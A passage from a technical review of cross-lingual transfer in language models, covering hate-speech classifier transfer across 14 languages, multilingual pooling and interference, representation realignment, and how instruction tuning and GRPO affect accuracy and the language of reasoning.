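| Korean | 39 | 43 | 51 | 41 | 41 | 53 | **76** |

The diagonal holds the in-language baselines, A({t}, t), and every other cell is a zero-shot score, A({s}, t), for a source language s. The useful quantity is the difference A({s}, t) − A({t}, t), which for Persian is −2 with Arabic data and −20 with English data. A positive difference means that fine-tuning on s gave a better score on t than fine-tuning on t itself.

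Comparisons are safest within a row, because the test set stays the same. The test sets in a column differ in difficulty, so a high score may only mean that the test is easy.

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "hate" and "not hate". The F1 for a class combines the share of posts the model puts in that class that belong there with the share of that class's posts it finds. On a balanced test set, random guessing scores about 50 and always giving the same answer scores 33, so many off-diagonal scores are no better than guessing. A score near 39 suggests that the model puts nearly everything in one class. Such a model may still rank posts sensibly but have the wrong threshold between the classes, which a few labelled examples in the test language could fix.

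The matrix is also far from symmetric. Fine-tuning on Arabic gives a score of 79 on Indonesian, but fine-tuning on Indonesian gives only 49 on Arabic. The first-order rule cannot explain this gap, but differences between the datasets might.

### Hate speech in 14 languages

Bokaei and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as their main model and repeated the experiments on Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B. They took existing datasets, mostly from Twitter, and reduced all labels to "hate" or "not hate". Where they could, they gave each language about 9,000 balanced training examples, but Persian had only 2,060.

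They identified five clusters by inspecting the matrix:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

Turkish is in none of the clusters. The European cluster is the clearest, with every pair scoring between 65 and 80 on Gemma-3. The first cluster is looser than its label suggests, since a classifier fine-tuned on Indonesian data scores 73 on Persian but only 41 on Urdu.

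The scores published by Bokaei and colleagues do not support their claim that fine-tuning on Arabic or Indonesian data gives better results on Persian than fine-tuning on Persian data. The table gives the strongest results from using another language's data on each of the three models.

| Test language | Training data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-4-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | Persian | 80 | 75 | 82 |
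| | Arabic | 80 | 73 | 75 |
| | Indonesian | 79 | 73 | 75 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 85 | 75 | 84 |
| | Urdu | 85 | 82 | 84 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 79 | 70 | 78 |
| | Urdu | 79 | 76 | 80 |
| Malay | Malay | 78 | 71 | 79 |
| | Indonesian | 78 | 75 | 79 |

For Persian, the borrowed data tie on Llama and lose on both Gemma models. The Persian test set has only 230 posts, so a difference of two or three points means little anyway. A tie is still useful to someone without Persian data, but the Arabic set was more than four times as large as the Persian one. Urdu has a better claim. Its data beat Hindi and Bengali data clearly on Gemma-3, and the Bengali training set was as large as the Urdu one. (The paper elsewhere lists lower Llama baselines, 80 for Hindi and 70 for Bengali, and against those Urdu would win on Llama too.)

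Korean, Chinese and Malay transferred weakly in both directions. Averaged over the 13 other test languages, a Gemma-3 model trained on Malay scored 44 and models trained on Korean or Chinese scored 48, compared with 59 for one trained on English. As test languages, the three averaged between 45 and 49. Their training sets are small, but size cannot be the whole reason, because Persian has the smallest set and averaged 51 as a source, while Bengali has a full-sized set and averaged 45. Transfer to Korean also depends on the model. Llama trained on English scored 73 on Korean, two points below Llama trained on Korean, but the Gemma models trained on English scored only 53 and 57.

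Some of the transfer looks less impressive when compared with a model that was not fine-tuned on hate speech. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, scored 76 on French, 79 on Spanish and 74 on German. Llama fine-tuned on English hate speech scored 78, 74 and 69, so a developer would have done better on Spanish and German by asking the instruction-tuned model directly.

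Bokaei and colleagues also read the posts that different models got right. Open insults and threats transferred well, even between distant languages. For example, a model trained on Persian recognised a French death wish that contained a racial slur. Sarcasm and allusion transferred badly. A model trained on Spanish caught crude Chinese insults against feminists but missed a post that blamed an emperor's ruin on a consort's family, a historical reference used to belittle women. Models trained on Korean did much better on such posts. Bokaei and colleagues hypothesise that shared culture explains some of the clusters.

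### Pooling all the languages

The same study tested three forms of joint fine-tuning. One model trained on all 14 datasets, about 97,000 examples, and another trained on 2,000 examples from each language. The third set-up used one model per cluster.

| Language | Training examples | Own data | All data | Equal shares | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 7,483 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
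| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| German | 9,008 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Turkish | 9,010 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 9,005 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 3,403 | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
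| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |

Pooling the training data from all fourteen languages helped seven of them by two to five points and hurt the other seven by three to sixteen. Such losses are called negative interference. Persian lost 13 points even when each language contributed an equal share of the data, although that mixture contained nearly all the Persian data. Bokaei and colleagues describe the languages that got worse as low-resource. That fits Persian and Malay, but Bengali had as many examples as English and also lost 13 points.

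Pooling the languages' training data improved results by three points on PAWS-X, where every language had the same sentence pairs and labels. The hate-speech data came from separate teams that collected different posts and defined hate speech differently, so the pooled model had to learn a single decision boundary for 14 versions of the task.

Training on clusters of languages raised the average score from 85 to 88 and lowered no language's score. This overstates the gain a developer could expect, because Bokaei and colleagues chose the clusters by looking at scores on the same test sets. They acknowledge this and, as a further check, trained on a cluster without the test language. Training on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian data together gave a score of 93 on Arabic, two points higher than training on Arabic data. That is hard to believe, since training on Persian alone gave 63 on Llama, and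 none of the three languages alone gave more than 71 on either Gemma model. Someone should check whether Arabic examples remained in the training set.

### Choosing a source language

Building a full matrix takes labelled data in every language, so predicting which source languages transfer well would save work. Bokaei and colleagues correlated the transfer scores of their 182 language pairs with three possible predictors. The rank correlation was 0.46 for similarity of grammar and other linguistic features, 0.35 for overlap between the years of data collection, and −0.19 for difference in dataset size. Linguistic similarity therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank.

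The similarity between languages' gradients is a better predictor. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2023), in *GradSim*, fine-tuned one model on all the languages together and recorded each language's average gradient in every epoch. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair of languages, using only the gradients of the classification head. They then used a search to divide the languages into groups with high average similarity and trained one model per group.

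They tested the method on three tasks: classifying sentiment in tweets in 12 African languages, finding names in 15 languages, and tagging parts of speech in 27. The table shows the sentiment results. The middle column is the correlation between each measure and the actual transfer between pairs of languages, and the last is the average F1 score after training in the groups that measure produced.

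| Grouping of the 12 languages | Correlation with transfer | Sentiment F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all languages | – | 60.0 |
| One model per language | – | 68.3 |
| Language family | 0.09 | 66.2 |
| Linguistic features | 0.35 | 68.9 |
| Sentence vectors, pretrained model | 0.40 | 68.8 |
| Sentence vectors, fine-tuned model | 0.47 | 69.6 |
| Gradients, lowest layer | 0.45 | 68.2 |
| Gradients, classification head | 0.70 | 71.3 |
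| Measured transfer scores | 1.00 | 71.5 |

Grouping languages by head gradients worked almost as well as grouping them by measured transfer scores, which a developer can get only by training and testing a model for every language. Grouping by language family worked worse than training on each language separately.

Head gradients probably predict transfer better than sentence vectors because they also reflect the model's errors, and so indicate whether two languages need the same correction. Similarity of topic also matters, and its correlation with transfer (0.51) was higher than that of linguistic features. The most distinctive words in the Swahili and Amharic tweets were about government and public affairs, while those in the Xitsonga tweets were about everyday life. Swahili trained well with Amharic and badly with Xitsonga, although Swahili and Xitsonga belong to the same language family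 and Amharic does not.

The gains from grouping languages were smaller on the other tasks. In name-finding, the groups averaged 86.4, against 85.0 for one model trained on all languages and 75.9 for separate models. The single model scored nine points higher than separate models here, although it had scored eight points lower on sentiment. An automatic procedure produced all the name labels, so they follow similar conventions in every language. Some languages also had little data of their own. Yoruba scored 7.7 with its own model and 86.2 in its group. In part-of-speech tagging, all the methods scored within 0.3 points of each other.

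### Making the languages more alike

Muller and colleagues found better transfer between languages with more similar vectors, so training a model to give translations similar vectors might improve poor transfer. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* tested this by training XLM-R further on translated sentences in four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. The extra training used one or more of three objectives. The first pulled the vectors of translated sentences together, the second did something similar for word pieces, and the third continued the ordinary prediction of hidden words. Training a separate model for each of the seven combinations of objectives on each language pair produced 28 models.

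The researchers then fine-tuned each model in English and tested it in nine other languages. They used both full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, and head-only fine-tuning, which freezes the model and trains just the classification head.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Accuracy of original XLM-R (%) | Change after extra training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Full | 72 | −3 to +4 |
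| Part-of-speech tagging | Head only | 63 | −9 to +10 |
| Topic classification | Full | 88 | −4 to +1 |
| Topic classification | Head only | 72 | −20 to +15 |

With full fine-tuning, most changes were no larger than the variation between runs. With head-only fine-tuning, the sentence objective raised topic accuracy by 10 to 15 points in every case, but the best of these models reached 87%, compared with 88% for the original XLM-R after full fine-tuning. The word-piece objective alone lowered topic accuracy by 6 to 20 points. For tagging with head-only fine-tuning, continuing hidden-word prediction alone usually produced the largest gains, although this objective does not train the model to represent translations similarly.

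The method brought the languages closer, particularly in the eighth of the twelve layers. But some language pairs had little room for improvement. Spanish and English sentences, for example, already had a similarity of about 0.98. According to the paper, fine-tuning partly undoes the alignment because the gradients of the two objectives often conflict, especially for tagging.

Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking what Matters*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a much wider set of languages. They realigned XLM-R and mBERT by averaging each sentence's vectors and pulling the averages for translated sentences closer together, then fine-tuned the whole model in English. The translations paired English with up to 65 languages. Average scores across tagging, name-finding and inference rose from 58.6 to 61.9 for XLM-R and from 55.8 to 59.0 for mBERT.

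The gains from realignment were almost entirely in low-resource languages. Those missing from the model's pretraining data gained up to 10 points, while better-resourced languages lost slightly. This largely agrees with the encoder study, whose nine test languages were all in XLM-R's pretraining data and are therefore the kind of language that realignment helps little.

The mixture of languages mattered as well as their number. When Nguyen and colleagues drew only ten languages at random, groups of languages with little online data did better than groups of well-resourced ones. XLM-R averaged 61.1 with the low-resource groups and 60.2 with the well-resourced groups.

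It is less clear whether similar vectors caused the gains. Realignment also trains the model on text in languages it has never seen, which could help by itself. Nguyen and colleagues found evidence against this explanation, since realignment also improved inference in ten languages of the Americas that were in neither the pretraining nor the realignment data. The remaining check is to train on the same sentences with hidden-word prediction alone, the control that did well on tagging in the encoder study.

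It is an open question whether realignment works in generative models. In a small test on Llama-3.1-8B, it raised scores for tagging from 38.8 to 41.9 and for inference from 56.5 to 57.8, but lowered the score for name-finding from 31.6 to 30.2.

### Sharing and transfer across 21 generative models

Researchers can compare models that already differ in how much their languages overlap, instead of changing a model's vectors. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured sharing in 21 generative models, then fine-tuned them in English on five tasks and tested them in up to nine other languages. The table gives the average score in the other languages for the smallest and largest model of each family. Guessing gives 33% on XNLI, 20% on the commonsense questions and 25% on the reading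 questions.

| Model | XNLI, English (%) | XNLI, others (%) | Commonsense, others (%) | Reading, others (%) | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 81.9 | 42.2 | 20.7 | 27.7 | 0.09 |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.8 | 52.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 0.15 |
| BLOOM-560M | 80.7 | 60.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 0.25 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 88.6 | 72.9 | 49.8 | 40.5 | 0.40 |
| XGLM-564M | 82.1 | 66.6 | 42.1 | 28.5 | 0.26 |
| XGLM-7.5B | 87.4 | 75.9 | 56.6 | 36.3 | 0.24 |
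| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.0 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.1 | 85.0 | 55.4 | 47.9 | 0.66 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 91.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 | 45.8 | 0.70 |

Larger models transferred better, with a smaller gap between English and the other languages. In Qwen3, the gap on XNLI fell from about 16 points to 7 as model size increased. But size did not make up for missing pretraining data. The largest OPT model, pretrained almost only on English, reached 90.8% in English and 34.4% in Arabic, about the rate of guessing.

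The scores for individual languages are noisy. In the Qwen3 family, Turkish accuracy on XNLI was 63%, 46%, 79%, 71% and 82%, from the smallest model to the largest. The scores also slightly overstate zero-shot transfer, because Holmström and colleagues describe choosing each model's learning rate by its accuracy in the test languages.

Interlingual local overlap, the score in the last column, measures how often the five nearest neighbours of each word piece's vector come from other languages. It runs from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete mixing. Across the 21 models, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, and 0.84 after allowing for model size. Centered kernel alignment, a widely used measure of how similar two sets of vectors are overall, had a correlation of only 0.14.

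Holmström and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the fact that nearly all of these models' vectors point in roughly the same direction. In the layers where languages overlap most, the average cosine between two random vectors was 0.86 to 0.99, so a high cosine between two translations is weak evidence that the model represents them as equivalent. This may partly explain why small rises in sentence similarity had so little effect in the encoder study, although Holmström and colleagues tested no encoders.

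Overlap therefore predicts transfer well but may not cause it, since more pretraining text in many languages would raise both. The models come from only five families, and the relation disappeared in XGLM, where the largest model transferred best on most tasks but had the lowest overlap score. The realignment results suggest that overlap matters when a language starts far from the others, and that increasing it helps little for languages the model already handles well.

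### Data quality, labels and tokenisation

A low score in a transfer matrix could come from a barrier between two languages or from any difference between their datasets. These causes are hard to distinguish in the hate-speech matrix. For example, one Malay post labeled as hate is a complaint about cars squeezing motorcycles off the road. A good model trained on another language's data should not classify that post as hate, but its answer would count as failed transfer.

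Label conventions may also create clusters. The English and French datasets, which transfer well to each other, have the same original labels and definition of hate, and the data for the four European languages come from one research group's collections. The Urdu definition includes profanity and vulgar insults. Urdu data are full of explicit slurs, according to Bokaei and colleagues, while the Hindi and Bengali data contain more sarcasm. That alone might make Urdu good training data for the easy cases. The correlation with linguistic similarity has the same problem, since related languages often have related datasets.

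Tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into word pieces, is a third source of confusion. The Urdu dataset comes from a paper on Roman Urdu, Urdu written in Latin letters, so shared spelling can explain little of its link with Hindi in Devanagari. In other language pairs, shared pieces could produce transfer without shared understanding. Holmström and colleagues checked for this by language. When they allowed for pieces shared with English, the correlation between overlap and transfer fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. They did not separate out other effects of tokenisation, such as the model cutting some scripts into many tiny fragments.

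XNLI scores are easier to interpret than hate speech scores because XNLI has the same examples in every language. For hate speech, a developer could translate the Arabic training set into Persian and fine-tune a separate classifier on each version. If the classifier trained on the Persian version did much better on Persian posts, the language barrier would be the main obstacle. If the two did equally well, the posts and their labels would matter more than the language, and choosing a source language would amount to choosing a dataset.

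## Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in one or several languages

A classifier that transfers badly from English to Korean picks the wrong label, while a generative model can also fail by solving a Korean problem but explaining the solution in English. Most experiments on tuning generative models find that training in one language improves performance in others. Their results differ on whether English is the best language to train in, partly because models often reason in English whatever the language of the question.

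### How developers tune a generative model

After pretraining, developers usually start with supervised instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. These responses influence the language of the model's output as well as its content, so a model trained on German responses becomes more likely to write in German.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward scores them. The reward is called verifiable if a program can check the result, such as the answer to a maths problem. Current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes how supervised tuning keeps the trace close to human language, while a verifiable reward does not constrain the trace, so its language can drift. Preference tuning, which reduced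 toxic text in 17 languages after English-only training, falls between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning because it uses ready-made responses but compares a better one with a worse one.

### Answers in the wrong language

Researchers call it language confusion when a model answers in a language the user did not ask for. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* that there is then no answer in the intended language from which to judge how well the skill transferred. They measure the problem with the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the right language.

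Other researchers make the score depend on whether the model responds in the right language. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, had GPT-3.5 grade chat responses from 1 to 6. Because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to penalize responses in the wrong language, they gave all such responses a 1. For sentence simplification, they multiplied the quality score by the share of outputs in the right language. A low score may therefore mean that the model cannot do the task in German, or only that it did the task in English.

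The correct answer to a maths benchmark question is a number, which is the same in nearly every language, so a model gets full marks on a Swahili question even if it reasons entirely in English. A high Swahili score therefore shows that the model understood and solved the questions, but not that it can reason in Swahili.

### What a few non-English examples do

By 2024, several groups had found that instruction tuning transfers across languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina reported in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) that English-only tuning generalises to other languages if there is enough data and the training settings take those languages into account. *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that tuning in English improved results in Korean and vice versa, with gains comparable to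 those from tuning in the tested language.

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, translated 4,640 examples into 11 more languages and used them to tune Google's PaLM 2-S. A larger model compared each tuned model's responses with those of a model tuned entirely on the test language, with a score of 50 meaning a tie. English was the best single tuning language on average. Replacing 40 of the English examples, about 1%, with examples in other languages improved the responses considerably, even in languages absent from the tuning data. When a fixed number of examples was split among three or four languages, the average score on unseen languages came close to 50, and adding more languages helped little.

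Kew and colleagues found much the same in Llama 2, whose pretraining text is mostly English. They started with 3,200 English conversations and, for each language they added, replaced 200 of them with conversations in that language. Two or three languages were enough, and the model's English responses did not get worse. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which were rare in pretraining, the responses looked plausible but were mostly nonsense.

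The few non-English examples probably taught Llama 2 mainly to reply in the language of the question. The gains were largest in chat and sentence simplification, where the response language matters, and smaller on structured tasks. This cannot fully explain PaLM 2's gains, because that model already replied in the right language after tuning in any single language and still improved.

Both groups kept the total number of examples fixed, so adding a language meant removing some English examples. Shaham and colleagues found that performance in English fell as its share shrank. As in pretraining, the cause could be interference or dilution. Chen, Ji and colleagues (*Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) instead held the computing budget constant and found that one multilingual model did as well as or better than separate models for each language.

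### Up to ten languages without less English

Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, avoided the displacement by giving each language the same number of examples regardless of how many languages were in the mixture. They ran supervised fine-tuning 220 times, combining 22 mixtures, two tasks and five pretrained models (Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion).

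For the maths task, the training data had 10,000 worked solutions per language, and the test was MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems that translators have put into many languages. For the second task, there were 3,174 dialogues per language in which the model must call an API by writing a command with the right name and arguments for another program. For each task, the data in the different languages were translations of the same examples.

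The mixtures used English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, with French, German, Russian, Chinese and Thai as extra training languages. Telugu appeared only in the tests. The table compares English plus one other language with English alone.

| Test language | Median change, API calling (points) | Median change, maths (points) | Comparisons in which two languages won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
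| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 | 87.5 |
| Another non-English language | +3.4 | +1.6 | 74.4 |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 | 75.0 |

Adding a second training language improved results in English. With more languages, results in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu generally kept improving, while English, Spanish and Japanese levelled off. Only the smallest model got clearly worse, and only at API calling, where its scores peaked at four training languages for the high-resource test languages and at five for the low-resource ones, then declined slightly. Dhaliwal and colleagues attribute this to interference in a model with little capacity. The larger models had no visible loss that conflict-aware optimisers could correct.

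The gain in English may come from extra training rather than from a second language. Each update used 512 examples, so the 3,174 English dialogues provide only about six updates per epoch, or fewer than 40 over the maximum six epochs. Adding Spanish doubles that number. Dhaliwal and colleagues consider six epochs enough for every run to converge, but 40 small updates is not many. Training on English alone for twice as many epochs, or with a reworded copy of each example, would show how much of the gain depends on another language. The 40 comparisons in English also share only ten English-only runs, one per model and task, so an unusually poor result in one of those runs would make four mixtures look good.

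Including the test language mattered more than the number of languages. In a regression over all the results, including it added 8.9 points. The coefficient for the number of languages implies a gain of about 3.6 points from going from one language to ten, and 0.7 points of that gain come from adding the second language.

Dhaliwal and colleagues also asked whether training on a variety of other languages can replace training on the test language. They compared mixtures of four, six or nine languages that excluded the test language with a mixture of English and the test language. As far as the tests could distinguish, the six- and nine-language mixtures did at least as well in Spanish, Japanese and English, including in English maths. For low-resource languages, mixtures of nine other languages matched including the test language in 62.5% of cases and never beat it. However, the larger mixtures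 had at least three times as much data, so the comparison does not show that a developer with nine languages should leave out a tenth. Testing that would require comparing nine languages with the same nine plus the test language.

### How GRPO can change the language of reasoning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train with a verifiable reward. The model writes several responses to the same question, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

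A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. Apart from limits on the size of the change, its gradient is the same as in supervised tuning on the model's own responses, with each response weighted by A_i. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

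Suppose a model answers a Ukrainian question eight times. It reasons in English twice and is right both times, and it reasons in Ukrainian six times and is right once. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.375. Before division by s, each correct response has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one has −0.375. The advantages add up to +1.25 for English and −1.25 for Ukrainian. The update therefore favours English, although the reward does not depend on language, and the next group of responses will probably contain more English.

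*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) documents this drift and calls it cross-lingual collapse. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of English grade-school maths problems, into five languages and trained three small models with GRPO on one language at a time. They measured accuracy on test problems in the training language and the share of response words in that language. The table shows six of the 15 combinations of model and language.

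| Model and training language | Accuracy before → after (%) | Words in that language before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

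OLMo2, which was pretrained mostly on English, switched to English in all five languages. The other two models shifted little toward English in Chinese and Japanese. In Llama's Ukrainian run, accuracy rose sharply between steps 100 and 250, as the model switched from Ukrainian to English. Llama also improved by 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai, so large gains do not always require a switch.

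Training on harder problems can make a model switch languages. Qwen trained on Korean GSM8K still wrote 94% Korean after 2,000 steps. With harder problems added to the training data, the Korean share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5% on GSM8K and from 27.1% to 46.7% on a harder test. Part of that rise must come from practice on harder problems, so the change of language cannot account for all of it.

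The researchers tried three remedies for Llama's drift away from Ukrainian, and each one lowered accuracy. An extra reward for writing in Ukrainian preserved the language but reduced the accuracy gain. Sampling less randomly during training kept Ukrainian above 80% of the words but lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on GSM8K and 10 to 12 points on the harder test. Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English together brought Ukrainian back to about 80% but lowered accuracy on the two tests by 7.4 and 14.4 points. Adding Korean alone did not stop the drift.

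### Why German training can beat English training

Drift may explain a surprising result in *Beyond English-Centric Training* by Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths in one language and tested it on MGSM in ten. The model scored 31.8% before any tuning.

| Training language | Supervised tuning (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.2 | 62.7 |
| Chinese | 46.9 | 66.0 |
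| German | 46.3 | 71.5 |

GRPO transferred much better than supervised tuning, and German was a better training language than English. The pattern also held for SmolLM3-3B, another small model. Huang and colleagues suggest that German's complex grammar may encourage more general reasoning, but their measurements of which language the models reasoned in fit a simpler explanation.

After GRPO in English, the model reasoned in German on 96% of the German questions in MMath500, a harder maths test. After GRPO in German, it did so on none of them, and it usually switched away from Chinese on Chinese questions too. The two models scored almost the same in English (62.7% and 62.8%), but the German-trained model averaged about 61% in the other five languages, against 54% for the English-trained one. German training seems to have taught the model to answer non-English questions in English or a mixture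 of languages, which English training did not encourage.

When Huang and colleagues added a reward for reasoning in the language of the question, the German-trained model's average fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, below the English-trained model's 55.7%. A prompt asking for German did not change the German-trained model's reasoning language, and its score barely changed. However, the German-trained model was also five points better on MGSM's English questions, which a change of reasoning language cannot explain.

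The language of the reasoning may also account for part of GRPO's lead over supervised tuning. Huang and colleagues used correct answers from a GRPO-trained model for supervised tuning, which reached 66.8%, compared with 46.3% for supervised tuning on the original solutions and 71.5% for GRPO. The training data therefore mattered more than the algorithm, and the GRPO-trained model's answers presumably contained the same switch to English.

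### GRPO in eleven languages

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) controlled the reasoning language and tested many more combinations. They used nine models with one to eight billion parameters: three pretrained and three further-tuned Qwen3 models, SmolLM3-3B and two instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models. They trained each model separately in each of the 11 languages of MGSM and once on a mixture of all 11.

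Every run lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight responses per question. The questions came from 62 kinds of puzzle, such as arithmetic and logic, that a program can generate in any of 14 languages. Because a question that the model always or never solves provides no training signal in GRPO, the program made a puzzle harder once the model got more than 70% of recent responses right. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for reasoning in a chosen language, which was English in one version and the language of the question in the other.

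The next table shows part of the results for the English-reasoning version. Each number is how much training raised accuracy on new puzzles of the kinds used in training, averaged over the nine models.

| Tested in ↓ / trained in → | English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Telugu | Swahili | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **25.9** | 22.4 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 23.8 |
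| Chinese | 20.5 | **27.5** | 20.8 | 21.9 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 23.1 |
| French | 21.8 | 22.1 | **25.6** | 24.6 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 23.2 |
| Spanish | 22.7 | 22.6 | 24.5 | **27.5** | 21.0 | 19.6 | 24.2 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 20.4 | **31.2** | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 20.5 | **32.2** | 20.7 |

Most of the gain from training on one language carried over to other languages. Models trained on Spanish did only one point worse on French than models trained on French. Training on all 11 languages did about as well as training on the best foreign language for each test language, although each language then supplied only about 2,900 of the 32,000 questions.

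The strong transfer is less surprising because the models wrote their reasoning in English in about 90% of responses, whatever language they had trained in. A model trained on Swahili questions was therefore mostly practising English reasoning about puzzles that are the same in every language. The models may also have learned habits that don't depend on language, such as finishing with an answer in the required format. The table provides little evidence about whether a skill practised in Swahili sentences transfers to French ones.

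Low-resource languages benefited most from their own data. Swahili scores rose 32.2 points with Swahili training and 20.5 with Telugu, the best foreign source. Telugu scores rose 31.2 points with Telugu training and 23.1 with Bengali. Since the reasoning was mostly in English, the extra benefit probably comes from learning to understand the questions, which would be hard for a model pretrained on little Swahili.

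Fine-tuning in Swahili produced an average gain of 19.4 points in the other ten languages, less than fine-tuning in English (21.2), Telugu (21.7) or Spanish (22.8). Telugu has little pretraining text but did as well as English, so a lack of pretraining text does not make a language a poor source of transfer.

English was often not the best source language, and it was the worst of the ten foreign sources for Swahili. Switching to English reasoning cannot explain this, because the reward encouraged English reasoning in every run. A likely reason is that English questions, unlike those in any other language, give a model no practice at understanding non-English text. The exact ranking is uncertain because the differences between sources are often only a point or two, and Dobler and colleagues ran each combination once.

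### What training without English can damage

On 30 kinds of puzzle not in the training data, gains were smaller, mostly between 5 and 10 points, and training in the test language was no longer consistently best. On grade-school maths, the three pretrained Qwen3 models improved by 49 to 61 points, about equally in the training language and in other languages.

The tuned Qwen3 models got much worse at hard maths. Averaged over the 11 training languages, the four-billion-parameter model lost 15.7 points in its training language and 20.7 in the others. Training on English questions mostly prevented the losses, while training on a mixture of all 11 languages did so less reliably. Training on Swahili or Telugu also severely damaged the models' performance on puzzles that contain a lot of English text, though not in the training language.

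This is negative interference in the strict sense, since the models did worse than before fine-tuning. In the transfer table, English data was a mediocre source of new skills, but here it protected skills the models already had, probably because earlier post-training had taught those skills largely in English. Dobler and colleagues did not use a common penalty for moving away from the original model or tune the settings for each combination, so more careful training might avoid some of the damage.

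### The price of reasoning in the user's language

A user who reads only Bengali cannot check reasoning written in English. Prompting a model to reason in the user's language is easy but tends to reduce accuracy. In *LANG* (2026), prompting Qwen2.5-3B raised the share of reasoning traces in the question's language from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%. The paper's proposed method, reinforcement learning with hints adapted to each language, reached near-perfect language consistency without that loss.

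Training seems to reduce the disadvantage of reasoning in the question's language instead of English. In the study by Dobler and colleagues, models rewarded for English reasoning were only 1.3 to 4.1 points ahead of those rewarded for reasoning in the question's language. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or Chinese. The comparison covers only models that already used the language in at least 2.5% of their traces, because a reward cannot encourage what a model never does. It therefore leaves out many of the cases where the gap would be largest.

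Supervised tuning can teach a model behaviour it does not yet show, because the developer supplies the reasoning traces. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tuned Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on a large set of English reasoning traces, translated traces in 44 other languages and ordinary instructions without reasoning in 67. The tuned model reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time on all six benchmarks. A twin model with only English traces was at most two or three points more accurate on five of them. On the sixth, PolyMath, which includes competition-level problems, the twin scored 18.6% and the multilingual model 11.1%.

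In smaller experiments, Mofakhami and colleagues varied the number of languages with translated traces. On MGSM questions in languages without such traces, the model reasoned in the question's language 14% of the time after training on one language besides English, 35% after two and 60% after ten. Accuracy hardly changed, so they saw no interference. But each language added up to 5,000 traces, so some of the improvement may come from the larger number of non-English traces.

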